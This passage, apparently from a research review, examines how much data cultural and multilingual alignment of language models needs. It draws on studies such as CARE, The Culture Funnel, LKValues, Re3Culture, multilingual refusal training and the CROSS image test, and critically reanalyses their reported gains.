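CARE trained six Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the Chinese pairs (about 380, 760, 1,130 and 1,513). A quarter of the data already helped, particularly the smaller models. Scores were still rising at the full amount, so the experiment doesn't show how many pairs would be enough.

Percentages can make the benefit look larger than it is. The biggest gain in the main experiment, reported as 29%, is Llama's on Chinese culture:

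(4.89 − 3.78) / 3.78 = 29%

The 29% gain is relative to the model's own starting score, not to its distance from a perfect score. The same gain of 1.1 points would be only 15% for Qwen, which started at 7.29. A large percentage gain from a small part of the data may just mean that the model started low.

### What preference pairs can't supply

Mistral started with the lowest average score and gained the least, with increases of 0.08 points on Chinese culture, 0.27 on Arab culture and 0.01 on Japanese culture. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help, and that models that start stronger benefit more.

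The breakdown by category supports the need for knowledge. These are averages over all twelve combinations:

| Category | Score before | Gain from CARE | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 4.5 | 0.58 | 2 of 12 |
| Opinion | 5.2 | 0.51 | 1 of 12 |
| Social norms | 4.6 | 0.38 | 0 of 12 |
| Entities | 3.7 | 0.29 | 3 of 12 |
| Literacy | 2.9 | 0.17 | 3 of 12 |

The models scored lowest on entities and literacy and improved least on them. A preference pair can teach a model to prefer a tactful answer about visiting someone's parents, but a pair about one proverb doesn't help with the next proverb. Social norms was the only category in which no score fell, but each score covers just 30 questions, so small differences may be noise.

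The evidence that a stronger start brings a larger gain is weak, since the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1 across the twelve combinations. Llama had low starting scores but gained the most on every culture. Qwen started highest on Chinese culture and gained only 0.33, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

The number of pairs doesn't explain the differences between cultures either. Arabic had the fewest pairs, yet its average gain was 0.45 points, close to the 0.48 for Chinese and about twice the 0.22 for Japanese. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor Japanese results to the models' limited exposure to Japanese culture in training.

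They tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through continued pretraining in Japanese. These are the scores on Japanese culture:

| Model | Before CARE | After CARE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 2.63 | 3.11 | 0.48 |
| Llama with continued pretraining | 5.69 | 6.01 | 0.32 |

Continued pretraining raised the score by 3.06 points, more than six times as much as the CARE preference pairs did on the original model. The two models may also have had different assistant training, which may explain some of the gain. The extra knowledge didn't make the pairs more effective, since they added slightly less after continued pretraining than before.

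The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict most of this. The two methods also differ greatly in scale. The Gemma model in the NADA study underwent continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, while CARE's Japanese set has 757 pairs.

Some cultural knowledge may be rare even in a huge body of text, because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Guo and colleagues found that Chinese speakers could immediately answer 96% of the questions on social norms but only half of those on entities. They also scored the top ten Google results for each question and kept the best score. For Chinese culture, these best scores averaged 6.53 on literacy but 2.69 on social norms. Yet most of the models did better on norms than on literacy, so they may infer norms from many texts that never state them directly.

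### Other tests and foreign questions

CARE's test questions came from the same collection as its training questions, so the researchers also used two outside tests: BLEnD, which has short questions about everyday life in different countries, and Include, which is multiple-choice. All eight Chinese results improved, by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points, as did all four Japanese results, by up to 1.2 points. Five Arabic results rose and three fell, one of them by 6.1 points, and Guo and colleagues identify Include as the problem. The models' general ability did not decline.

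Another experiment tested whether the pairs have to be about the model's target culture. The researchers trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about the local culture, about foreign cultures, or half of each. All the pairs were in the local language:

| Training pairs | Chinese culture (675 pairs) | Arab culture (547 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 3.30 |
| Foreign only | 4.69 | 2.98 |
| Local only | 4.87 | 3.51 |
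| Half of each | 4.94 | 3.54 |

The mixture scored highest on both cultures, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that geographic variety helps. But its lead over local pairs is only 0.07 points in Chinese and 0.03 in Arabic, which could easily be chance with 150 test questions. The more useful finding is that half of the local pairs could be replaced without any visible loss.

The Chinese results also help explain Llama's large gain. Pairs about other countries improved it more than four fifths as much as pairs about China did. Llama had probably learned a fair amount about China in pretraining but was poor at answering in Chinese, and almost any good pairs in Chinese could improve that. With 675 pairs about China, it scored 4.87, about the same as the 4.89 it reached with all 1,513 pairs, so its gains may already have levelled off.

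The Arabic results don't fit this explanation. Training Llama on foreign pairs made it worse on Arab culture. Even on questions about foreign cultures, it scored 2.71 after training on foreign pairs and 3.40 after training on local ones. The foreign pairs seem to have had some problem other than their subject, perhaps the quality of their answers.

### How much culture the training data contains

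If alignment depends on what a model has already learned, it matters how often each training stage touches on culture. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tried to measure this at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They used Cohere's model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets. For each item the model chose a subject, a task, a place and a type of cultural content, such as factual knowledge, values, behaviour in context or stereotypes. It could also choose "no culture". These are the results for one widely used dataset from each stage:

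| Stage | Dataset | Items tagged | Culturally marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

Overall, the preference set has a larger cultural share than the SFT set, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. The reason is that mathematics problems, which rarely mention culture, make up 42% of the tagged items in Dolci Instruct, the SFT set, and 4% in UltraFeedback, the preference set. Within seven of the eleven subject areas, the preference set has the smaller cultural share. In the humanities and arts, for example, its share is 36%, compared with 49% in the SFT set.

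The drop after pretraining is large, but the method probably exaggerates it. The tagger processed whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later stages. A long document has more chances to mention something cultural. The pretraining sample also included 10,000 documents for most languages, however rare, so English made up only about 12% of it. The four datasets come from different projects, so they don't show what any single model learned from.

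The cultural tag is also broad. Under the tagging instructions, a request to translate a book passage counts as cultural, and so does an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. The share of SFT data that could teach a norm must therefore be well below 12%.

To check the tags, three native speakers in each of seven language groups labelled 100 prompts. They often disagreed about culture (alpha between 0.24 and 0.57). Agreement between the model and the majority of the annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Tags for place were far more reliable. Because agreement on culture was so low, the exact shares are not very reliable, but tagging errors can hardly explain a fall from 65% to 0.8%.

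The shortage of cultural data at the later stages can be avoided. Volunteers in many countries wrote the Aya Dataset, and 68% of its prompts were culturally marked. The share was 24% in a collection of real chatbot conversations, twice that of the SFT data, so users seem to raise cultural matters more often than developers train for them. Answers to value surveys are another possible source of cultural data.

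When Sahu and colleagues added more languages to a dataset, it covered more places, but its share of cultural content soon stopped rising. Coverage of those places was also very uneven. Among the 50 places that CulturaX's cultural documents mention most, only one is in Africa and one in South America. Egypt accounts for 19% of the Arabic documents with a known location, and Morocco for 6%. A model trained on plenty of Arabic text may therefore still learn little about Moroccan customs.

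### Adding cultural tags to the training data

Sahu and colleagues then tried to get more from existing cultural data. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci Instruct into 66 other languages, which gave about 3.1 million SFT examples. They trained one copy of a 3.35-billion-parameter base model on these examples and a second copy on the same examples with the tags added to the prompts and answers. They removed some of the tags at random so that the second copy would learn to supply them itself.

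The tags raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a particular country. Accuracy rose by six points on a test of social bias and fell by one point on BLEnD, which tests cultural knowledge. These results are consistent with tags helping a model detect that culture is relevant but not teaching it new facts.

The NormAd gain depends on how the models answer. When they reasoned step by step before answering, the tags lowered accuracy by about four points, both in English and across languages. The researchers ran each test only once, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

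They also fine-tuned a finished assistant on only the culturally marked examples, about 475,000 in all. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, fell by 0.8 on BLEnD and fell by 5.0 in mathematics. The selection was far less varied than its size suggests. If 15% of the original 50,000 prompts were cultural, it had only about 7,500 different prompts, each repeated in dozens of languages, and translating a prompt adds no information about the places where people speak the new language. CARE's pairs and these examples trained different models by different methods, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a few hundred questions that native speakers chose and judged seem more useful than hundreds of thousands of examples that merely mention a culture.

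## Survey-based value data from CultureLLM to Sri Lanka

CARE's annotators had to rate thousands of answers before training could start. Collecting human judgements through value surveys takes less work, because people have already answered them or can do so in a few minutes. In 2026, a Sri Lankan project turned a survey of 205 people into about 150,000 training scenarios. Earlier work used 50 survey questions, or as few as five survey answers placed in a prompt.

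### From survey answers to examples

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, work, politics and similar subjects. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) used the survey's seventh wave, which began in 2017 and targeted 57 countries. They took 237 questions that other researchers had rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences. For instance, the model completes "Religion is _ to me" with either "important" or "unimportant".

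The original questions often ask how strongly a person agrees, so the researchers combined the answers at each end of the scale and kept the majority's side. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 people in one country use a scale from 1 to 10 to say whether children suffer when a woman works for pay:

Answers from 1 to 5 (disagree): 480

Answers from 6 to 10 (agree): 520

The finished example reads "I agree that when a woman works for pay, the children suffer." It would be the same if 950 people had agreed, and the opposite if 21 people had answered 5 instead of 6. A model trained on such examples can learn the majority view but not how divided the country is. To match the population, a developer would have to preserve the split, perhaps by including both answers in a 52 to 48 ratio.

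### Fifty questions for training and five in a prompt

*CultureLLM* (2024) was an early attempt to train on this survey. The researchers started with 50 questions, used a language model to reword them into more examples, and fine-tuned models on the results. Rewording helps a model recognise the same question in different forms, but it adds no new information about people's opinions. If each question had 20 versions, the dataset for a country would have 1,000 examples but still only 50 facts about what people there think.

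Choenni and Shutova used prompting instead of training. They gave the model five survey questions, each with the majority answer from the target country, and then asked it a different question from the survey. They chose the five questions that shared the most words and letter sequences with the test question.

The main test used Llama 3 8B, in English, with answers from the United States. The model answered each of the 237 questions ten times. On 117 of them, at least one of the ten answers differed from the majority view. With the five examples in the prompt, the share of matching answers rose on 73% of those questions, usually enough to remove most of the mismatch. Shuffling the examples did not change the 73% figure, but randomly chosen examples worked less well.

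That is a large effect for five examples, but the setting was easy. Models are trained on a lot of text about American values, and Choenni and Shutova say the method works only if a model already associates a culture's values with one another, a condition that also limited CARE. The choice of similar questions may have made the task easier still, because a model given "Family is important to me" can answer a question about friends correctly by repeating "important", without inferring anything about the country.

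### How 205 people became 150,000 scenarios

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models in both Sinhala and English on values that Sri Lankans hold. They collected candidate values from international questionnaires and suggestions from seven chatbots, then wrote a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They hoped for 385 responses in 30 days and got 205. More than half the respondents supported 40 of the 51 candidate values.

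The rest of the process was mostly automatic:

1. GPT-5 Mini read about 73,000 Sri Lankan news items in English and attached a value to each one that clearly involved one. This left 46,717 items.
2. The same model turned these into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with a value and an explanation of how the scenario supports it.
3. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions, using a fixed list of translations for the names of values.

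In one scenario, the police arrest a dead businessman's wife and an employee on suspicion of involvement in his death. The value is justice, and according to the model answer, the arrest supports it by upholding the rule of law.

Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 examples at each of the first two steps and largely agreed with one another. But the format leaves out the hardest part of a value judgement, which is deciding which value applies, whether someone has violated it and what to do when two values conflict. The prompt already names the value, and the explanation always says that the situation supports it.

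### Results on Qwen and Aya

The final training mix had 120,000 English examples, 120,000 Sinhala examples and 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues used it for SFT on three base models. They trained all three with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For one Qwen model, they also did a run that updated all the weights.

The test has 1,000 items in both languages. Each consists of a question and two statements, and the model has to say whether A, B, both or neither can be justified. About half the items come from Sinhala school examination questions. Gemini 3 Pro generated the others, and people checked them. In the table, an unusable answer is one that doesn't give any of the four options. The last column leaves these answers out:

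| Model | English correct | Sinhala correct | Sinhala unusable | Correct among usable Sinhala answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, base | 72.9% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights | 92.5% | 80.1% | 0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, base | 72.6% | 56.3% | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 73.6% | 73.5% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, base | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0% | 65.5% |
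| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.0% | 40.8% | 0% | 40.8% |

In Sinhala, the 9B Qwen model gained 17 points, but only because it gave fewer unusable answers. Its usable answers were slightly less accurate after training. The 4B model with all weights trained gained 31 points overall, but only about five when counting just usable answers.

Even the 74% or so that several of these models score in English may involve very little judgement. Muthugala and colleagues also report an F1 score that averages performance over the four possible answers. Suppose that A is correct for 74.2% of items and a model answers A every time:

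F1 for answer A: 2 × 0.742 × 1 / (0.742 + 1) = 0.852

F1 for the other three answers: 0

Average: 0.852 / 4 = 0.213

In English, both Qwen base models scored between 0.213 and 0.215, and the 9B model scored 0.213 to 0.214 after training. These models apparently answered A almost every time. The smaller Qwen model did learn, reaching 92.5% in English with all weights trained and 84.1% in Sinhala with LoRA. In Sinhala, training raised the 9B model's score only to about what it would get by always choosing A.

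Aya got worse in both languages, losing 25 points in Sinhala. Its most common mistake after training was to reject both statements when A was right. Yet when three Sri Lankan annotators gave 100 written explanations marks out of 10, Aya's average rose from 5.3 to 8.8 in English and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya learned to write explanations but couldn't apply this when choosing an answer, and that it may need different training settings. This is plausible, but the explanations were in the same format as the training data, so a high score is weaker evidence that Aya had learned the values.

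The general Sinhala instructions made up 29% of the Sinhala examples and may account for much of the improvement, because almost any instruction data in Sinhala should reduce the number of unusable answers from a base model. Muthugala and colleagues included them to keep the models from learning only to write explanations of values. They don't report a run with only the general data or only the value data, so we can't separate the two effects.

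Other models did well without any of this training. Qwen3 8B, an older assistant, scored 88.4% in English but only 60.7% in Sinhala. Gemma 4 31B scored above 95% in both languages, higher than any of the models trained on LKValues. Developers who can run a larger model may do better by switching to one than by training on 150,000 scenarios.

No run used a smaller amount of value data either. Each value had an average of 3,750 scenarios, and a tenth of them might have worked just as well.

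### Fifty-one decisions

The 205 respondents answered up to 41 main questions each, for a total of at most about 8,400 answers. The survey contributed only a decision to keep or drop each of 51 values to the training data, which amounts to 51 bits, or about six characters of text. The rest of the scenarios' content came from the news items and from what GPT-5 Mini had learned about Sri Lankan culture.

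Even those decisions had a limited effect. The list of values and keywords that guided the tagging still included eight of the 11 values that the survey had rejected. One of them was peace, which 32% of respondents had endorsed and which also appears as a label in the test. Some values passed narrowly, including equality with 52.5% support and justice with 52.7%. Each figure had a margin of error of about five points at 85% confidence, rather than the usual 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the respondents were volunteers, 162 of them Sinhalese and only three from the Burgher minority.

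The scenarios still have some use because the news items bring in thousands of real situations, but a developer shouldn't treat them as 150,000 observations of what Sri Lankans value. Putting all 40 values in a prompt would be a sensible baseline, since they would fit easily and five survey answers worked well for Choenni and Shutova. The study tried only a general instruction to answer as a Sri Lankan would.

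### Answers that change with the question

Even human respondents' survey answers depend on how a question is asked. Muthugala and colleagues noticed that many respondents called political freedom unimportant when asked about it directly but supported it more strongly in a scenario. Only 8% endorsed "anti-corruption", which probably reflects the questions used to measure it more than acceptance of corruption.

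Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that tests of cultural alignment are unreliable because a model's answers shift with the wording and format of the questions. The Sri Lankan results include an extreme case. Muthugala and colleagues gave every model the test twice, once with an instruction to follow Sri Lankan customs and once with an instruction to follow universal human values. In Sinhala, the 4B Qwen base model scored 41 points lower with the Sri Lankan instruction. After full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.3 points, so one benefit of the training may be more consistent answers.

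The instruction changed the scores of the strongest models, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, by less than two points in either language. This is good for reliability but raises a doubt about what the test measures. In one item, a colleague is spreading false rumours, and the model must choose between spreading a rumour in return and talking to the colleague calmly. People in most countries would choose to talk. The researchers say they are testing common human values in Sri Lankan settings, not values unique to Sri Lanka, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands where Sri Lankan norms differ.

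Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to the whole approach. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement, and an observer needs context to know that the wink is a message. They argue that surveys and lists of cultural facts leave out the context that gives behavior its meaning, and that more data of the same kind wouldn't help because the developer still hasn't said what a culturally appropriate answer would be. They recommend choosing a narrow setting, studying how people behave in it, and asking users from that culture to judge the model's responses.

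Orlowski and colleagues don't test their argument with an experiment, and their standard would be expensive to apply in every country. But the argument has a testable implication. If values depend on context as heavily as they argue, a person's answers to an abstract questionnaire should be a poor guide to what that person thinks is right in a particular situation.

### Asking people about particular situations

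Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested this with a new dataset called Re3Culture. They had 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in two standard value questionnaires. About 500 of them also worked through concrete questions, such as whether a person should avoid the spotlight. Each chose questions that seemed realistic, important and distinctive for their culture, then ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed inappropriate responses. They did all this twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

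One of the questionnaires measures ten basic values, such as security and self-direction. The researchers used each person's results to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link between questionnaire results and rankings may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated the participants' rankings into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would lower the measured accuracy. Still, the result supports Orlowski and colleagues.

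Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on law, rights and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices. A single list of national values, like the 40 in LKValues, can't represent that reversal.

Re3Culture also gives a reason to be careful with machine-written value data. When Yao and colleagues asked language models to play members of each culture, the models' answers varied less than people's. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. Scenarios written by GPT-5 Mini could have the same bias towards the best-known norms.

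Preference pairs have a different weakness, which is that even thousands of them about value-laden questions can reveal little about people's values. Yao and colleagues examined existing conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users had explained why they preferred one answer. Only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Having participants rank values directly avoids this problem, although the exact order may not matter much. A language model judged 95% of the written answers consistent with the participant's ranking, and it still judged 84.5% consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values.

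The study gives only indirect evidence of how many people are needed. Random subsets of a culture's sample, the smallest with about 40 to 70 people, came closer to that culture's full results than another culture's complete sample did. This is partly because each subset belongs to the sample it is compared with. The choice of people also matters, because groups within a culture, such as age groups, differed almost as much as the cultures did, and individuals vary further.

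The number of situations may be the tighter limit. Participants' priorities were most alike within the same culture and topic, so examples about family duties may not teach a model much about religion or work. Re3Culture's 6,402 worked situations cover 146 subtopics, or about 12 situations per subtopic in each culture. Yao and colleagues analyse the answers but don't report training a model on them, so it isn't known whether 12 are enough. A useful next experiment would be to train one copy of a base model on the 6,402 human answers and another on the same number of machine-written ones, and then ask people from each culture to judge both on subtopics left out of training.

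## Safety data for local harms in several languages

What people consider harmful varies between societies. A model trained on English refusals may fail to refuse the same requests in Latvian, and it may not recognise a request that is harmful only in Latvia. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes data-based methods as sharing the premise that safety depends mainly on how well the training data covers the local language and local definitions of harm. Experiments suggest that ordinary refusals often carry over to other languages without local data, but there is less evidence on local harms.

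### Harms that need local knowledge

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. The speakers labelled each prompt "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm and "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. For example, asking how to build a bomb is global, while asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated is local, because recognising the harm requires knowing that they are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

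Whether something is harmful can also depend on law or language. The guidelines for writers classify a question about using marijuana as local because many countries allow it. They also classify "little monkey" as local because it is an affectionate name for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian. The label was hard to apply, and the guidelines warn that many writers had used it incorrectly.

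| Language | Prompts | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 987 | 569 | 418 |
| French | 813 | 450 | 363 |
| Spanish | 782 | 510 | 272 |
| Hindi | 915 | 608 | 307 |
| Arabic | 900 | 730 | 170 |
| Russian | 1,007 | 747 | 260 |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 764 | 242 |
| Filipino | 1,009 | 512 | 497 |

### Training on one kind of harm

For training, Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. A language model reworded these 600 prompts, two models answered each new version, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 preference pairs, or about nine per original prompt. The researchers mixed them with 30,000 general pairs and trained the multilingual model Aya 23 8B, first with SFT on the better answers and then with DPO.

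Harmful answers fell by 57% after SFT and by 55% after both stages. The final model beat the original on general open-ended prompts 71% of the time, but it became worse at translation. French improved least, and harmful answers to local French prompts became more common.

The researchers then trained models on only one kind of harm. These are the shares of harmful answers, with the original model's rates calculated from the reported reductions:

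| Safety data | Local prompts: SFT | Local prompts: SFT + DPO | Global prompts: SFT | Global prompts: SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global examples removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, so much of what the model learned was not specific to a culture. Surprisingly, local examples worked best on both tests after DPO. Perhaps local prompts contain fewer obviously alarming words, so the model has to rely more on meaning. But after SFT alone, the three models scored within two points of one another on each test, so the evidence for local data comes from the DPO results.

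GPT-4 also missed many harmful answers. In a sample of the final model's answers, it marked 14.4% as harmful, while native speakers marked 30.5%. That gap is much larger than any difference between the three training sets. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be a poor judge of local harms in particular.

### Refusals that carry over to other languages

All six test languages were in that training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language needs examples of its own. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,889 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed by editing the weights, then used DPO to restore them. The table shows average unsafe rates:

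| Training pairs | 8B: six major languages | 8B: six smaller languages | 70B: six major languages | 70B: six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that English data alone is not enough. This holds for the 70B model, which still gave unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only training. The 8B model, however, did slightly better overall when trained on English pairs alone than on twelve times as many pairs in all the languages.

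However, the 8B model trained only on English often replied in the wrong language. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal is safe, but it may not help a user who doesn't read English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. In seven of the eleven other languages, English pairs produced a lower unsafe rate than pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for instance, the unsafe rate was 8.1% after training in Latvian and 6.2% after training in English. Transfer in the other direction was poor, since Latvian pairs left the unsafe rate in English at 35%.

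The researchers found better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. But Latvian and Lithuanian are also related, and training in either one protected the other much less well than training in English did. The model's existing ability in the training language probably matters more than how closely the languages are related. The synthetic Latvian pairs may also have been of lower quality.

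General knowledge barely changed, with average scores falling by no more than about 0.3 points. Over-refusal is a bigger worry, because every preferred answer in the dataset is a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests a Llama model trained on this dataset. The model gave almost no harmful answers in nine languages other than English, although only one of them, Italian, was in the training data. This could reflect excellent transfer across languages or over-refusal.

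These models also went through full safety training before the edit, and the edit may have left much of that training intact. As with Egida, the result may therefore not apply to a base model.

### English requests with local details

*How I Aligned Your Model* tests transfer on a larger scale. The researchers began with 2,000 harmful English requests for training and replaced the dangerous words with labelled gaps. They translated these templates into 43 other languages and filled the gaps with harmful, harmless or local details, such as the name of a local extremist group. The final mix had about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1.85 million general examples.

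Training helped almost as much in languages that were not in the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was already safety-trained, the unsafe rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 others. However, the Swiss model Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not in the training data, and Olmo 3 7B's unsafe rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though the training data included Amharic.

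The side effects were large. Llama's score in school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its score in general knowledge fell from 72.0% to 63.6%. Olmo's over-refusal rate in languages other than English rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The researchers suspect that the general examples partly caused the drop in mathematics.

Models gave unsafe answers about equally often to requests with local details and to otherwise identical requests with generic ones. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that drew unsafe answers in at least one version did so in both, so a test made only of translations would miss some failures. It is unclear whether local training examples prevent these failures, because every safety-trained model had the same mix of local and generic data.

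This method also misses some local harms. Each template starts as an English request that is already harmful, so the method could produce a request about a Persian-speaking extremist group but not the insult hidden in "little monkey".

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation for weak transfer. In the low-resource languages it covers, literal and localised versions of harmful prompts produced similar internal states, but both were only weakly connected to the model's representation of harm in English. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that this weak connection causes unsafe answers.

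### Seventeen thousand local questions

A much larger set of local examples comes from *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. The data first appeared in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024). The dataset covers 11 cultures, which the thesis defines by language, and contains 17,439 local questions, 1,138 global ones and about 6,700 safe ones.

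A language model without safety training wrote the harmful questions. Some preference pairs had one safe answer and one harmful answer. Others had two safe answers, and GPT-4 chose the better one.

Banerjee used the pairs to train three models with DPO and with ORPO, a method that combines preference training with SFT on the better answer. These are the unsafe rates on 348 new local questions:

| Model | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
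|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 4B | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |

The thesis reports Mistral's improvement as a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the second figure comes from the global test. ORPO clearly did better than DPO, which made Phi less safe on both tests. Banerjee attributes ORPO's advantage to its penalty on unsafe answers, but DPO also penalises the worse answer, so the SFT that ORPO adds seems a more likely reason.

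No general ability score fell by more than a point, and over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed. But XSTest doesn't test cultural questions, so it wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing ordinary ones, such as questions about Arab weddings.

The test may also require little local knowledge. One "local" question asks how Arab xenophobia stops people from accepting new ideas. A model can recognise the stereotype without information about any particular Arab country. Banerjee wrote the training and test questions by much the same method, so the large gains may mostly reflect better handling of hostile questions about named groups.

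### Cultural norms in pictures

A user can also break a norm without hostility. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CROSS, a test in which the problem appears only when the model combines a question with a picture. In one example, the user wants to buy a housewarming gift in Iran for a colleague who likes glass, and the picture shows wine glasses. A good answer would point out that alcohol is illegal there and suggest a different gift. The test has 1,284 questions about 16 countries.

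To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o turn quiz questions about culture into situations where someone might break a norm, then write suitable answers. This gave 1,094 examples from the tested countries and 1,152 from other countries. Text-only SFT on either set raised GPT-4o's cultural safety scores by 37 to 60 percentage points. In the better case, GPT-4o recognised the relevant norm 80% of the time, up from 20%.

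Examples from other countries probably taught GPT-4o to look for a norm and use what it already knew, since they could hardly have taught it the norms of Iran. Ordinary quiz questions did not have this effect. Training on 2,374 questions about other countries made little difference, while training on 1,581 about the tested countries improved most scores.

The size of the gain is less certain. GPT-4o wrote the training answers to satisfy the same four criteria it later used to grade the test. Every test question also involved a possible violation, so a model that always gave a warning could score well. The test needs matching harmless questions, such as one about giving the same wine glasses as a gift in France.

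SFT on examples from the tested countries lowered GPT-4o's score on a general test of image understanding from 68.9% to 63.3%, and SFT on examples from other countries lowered it to 66.7%. DPO on the same situations lowered the score by one to two points, but it improved cultural safety by only 3 to 28 points.

Two small open-weight models hardly improved with either method. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, followed local norms 8.5% of the time before SFT and 11.2% afterwards. On a culture quiz, the two models scored about 59%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the small models lacked the necessary knowledge, much as Mistral did in the CARE experiments.

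### The missing curve for each language

None of these experiments varies only the number of safety examples per language, so none measures the smallest number that works. The English learning curve, which flattens after a few hundred examples, may not apply to a language the model knows poorly.

Some languages may need no examples of their own for harms that people recognise everywhere. For local harms, the smallest human-written set that clearly helped was the Aakanksha study's 50 local prompts per language, which a model then reworded into several hundred. CROSS used an average of 68 examples per tested country, but examples from other countries also worked.

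The European experiment compared English with all 12 languages, which changed both the number of languages and the amount of data. One more run, with about 241 pairs from each language, would keep the total at 2,889 and show whether language variety helps by itself.

A developer could train models on 0, 50, 200 or 800 native-speaker prompts about local harms, adding English examples to keep the total constant. Native speakers would then need to judge the models' answers to new local prompts and to harmless questions on the same subjects.

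## People who disagree and the Community Alignment dataset

Native speakers of one language can still disagree about what makes a good answer, so a developer has to decide how many people to ask as well as how many judgements to collect. The number of people hardly matters for a request to help with a burglary, because almost everyone would give the same verdict. It matters much more when users want different answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss", where some users would want an answer that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one.

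### A thousand judgements from ten people

Suppose that 30% of a population prefers the religious answer and that each person always chooses in line with their own view. A developer wants to estimate that share from 1,000 judgements. For m people chosen at random and a true share p, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate as p(1 − p)/m. The typical error is the square root of this:

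Ten people, 100 judgements each: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 14 percentage points

1,000 people, one judgement each: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

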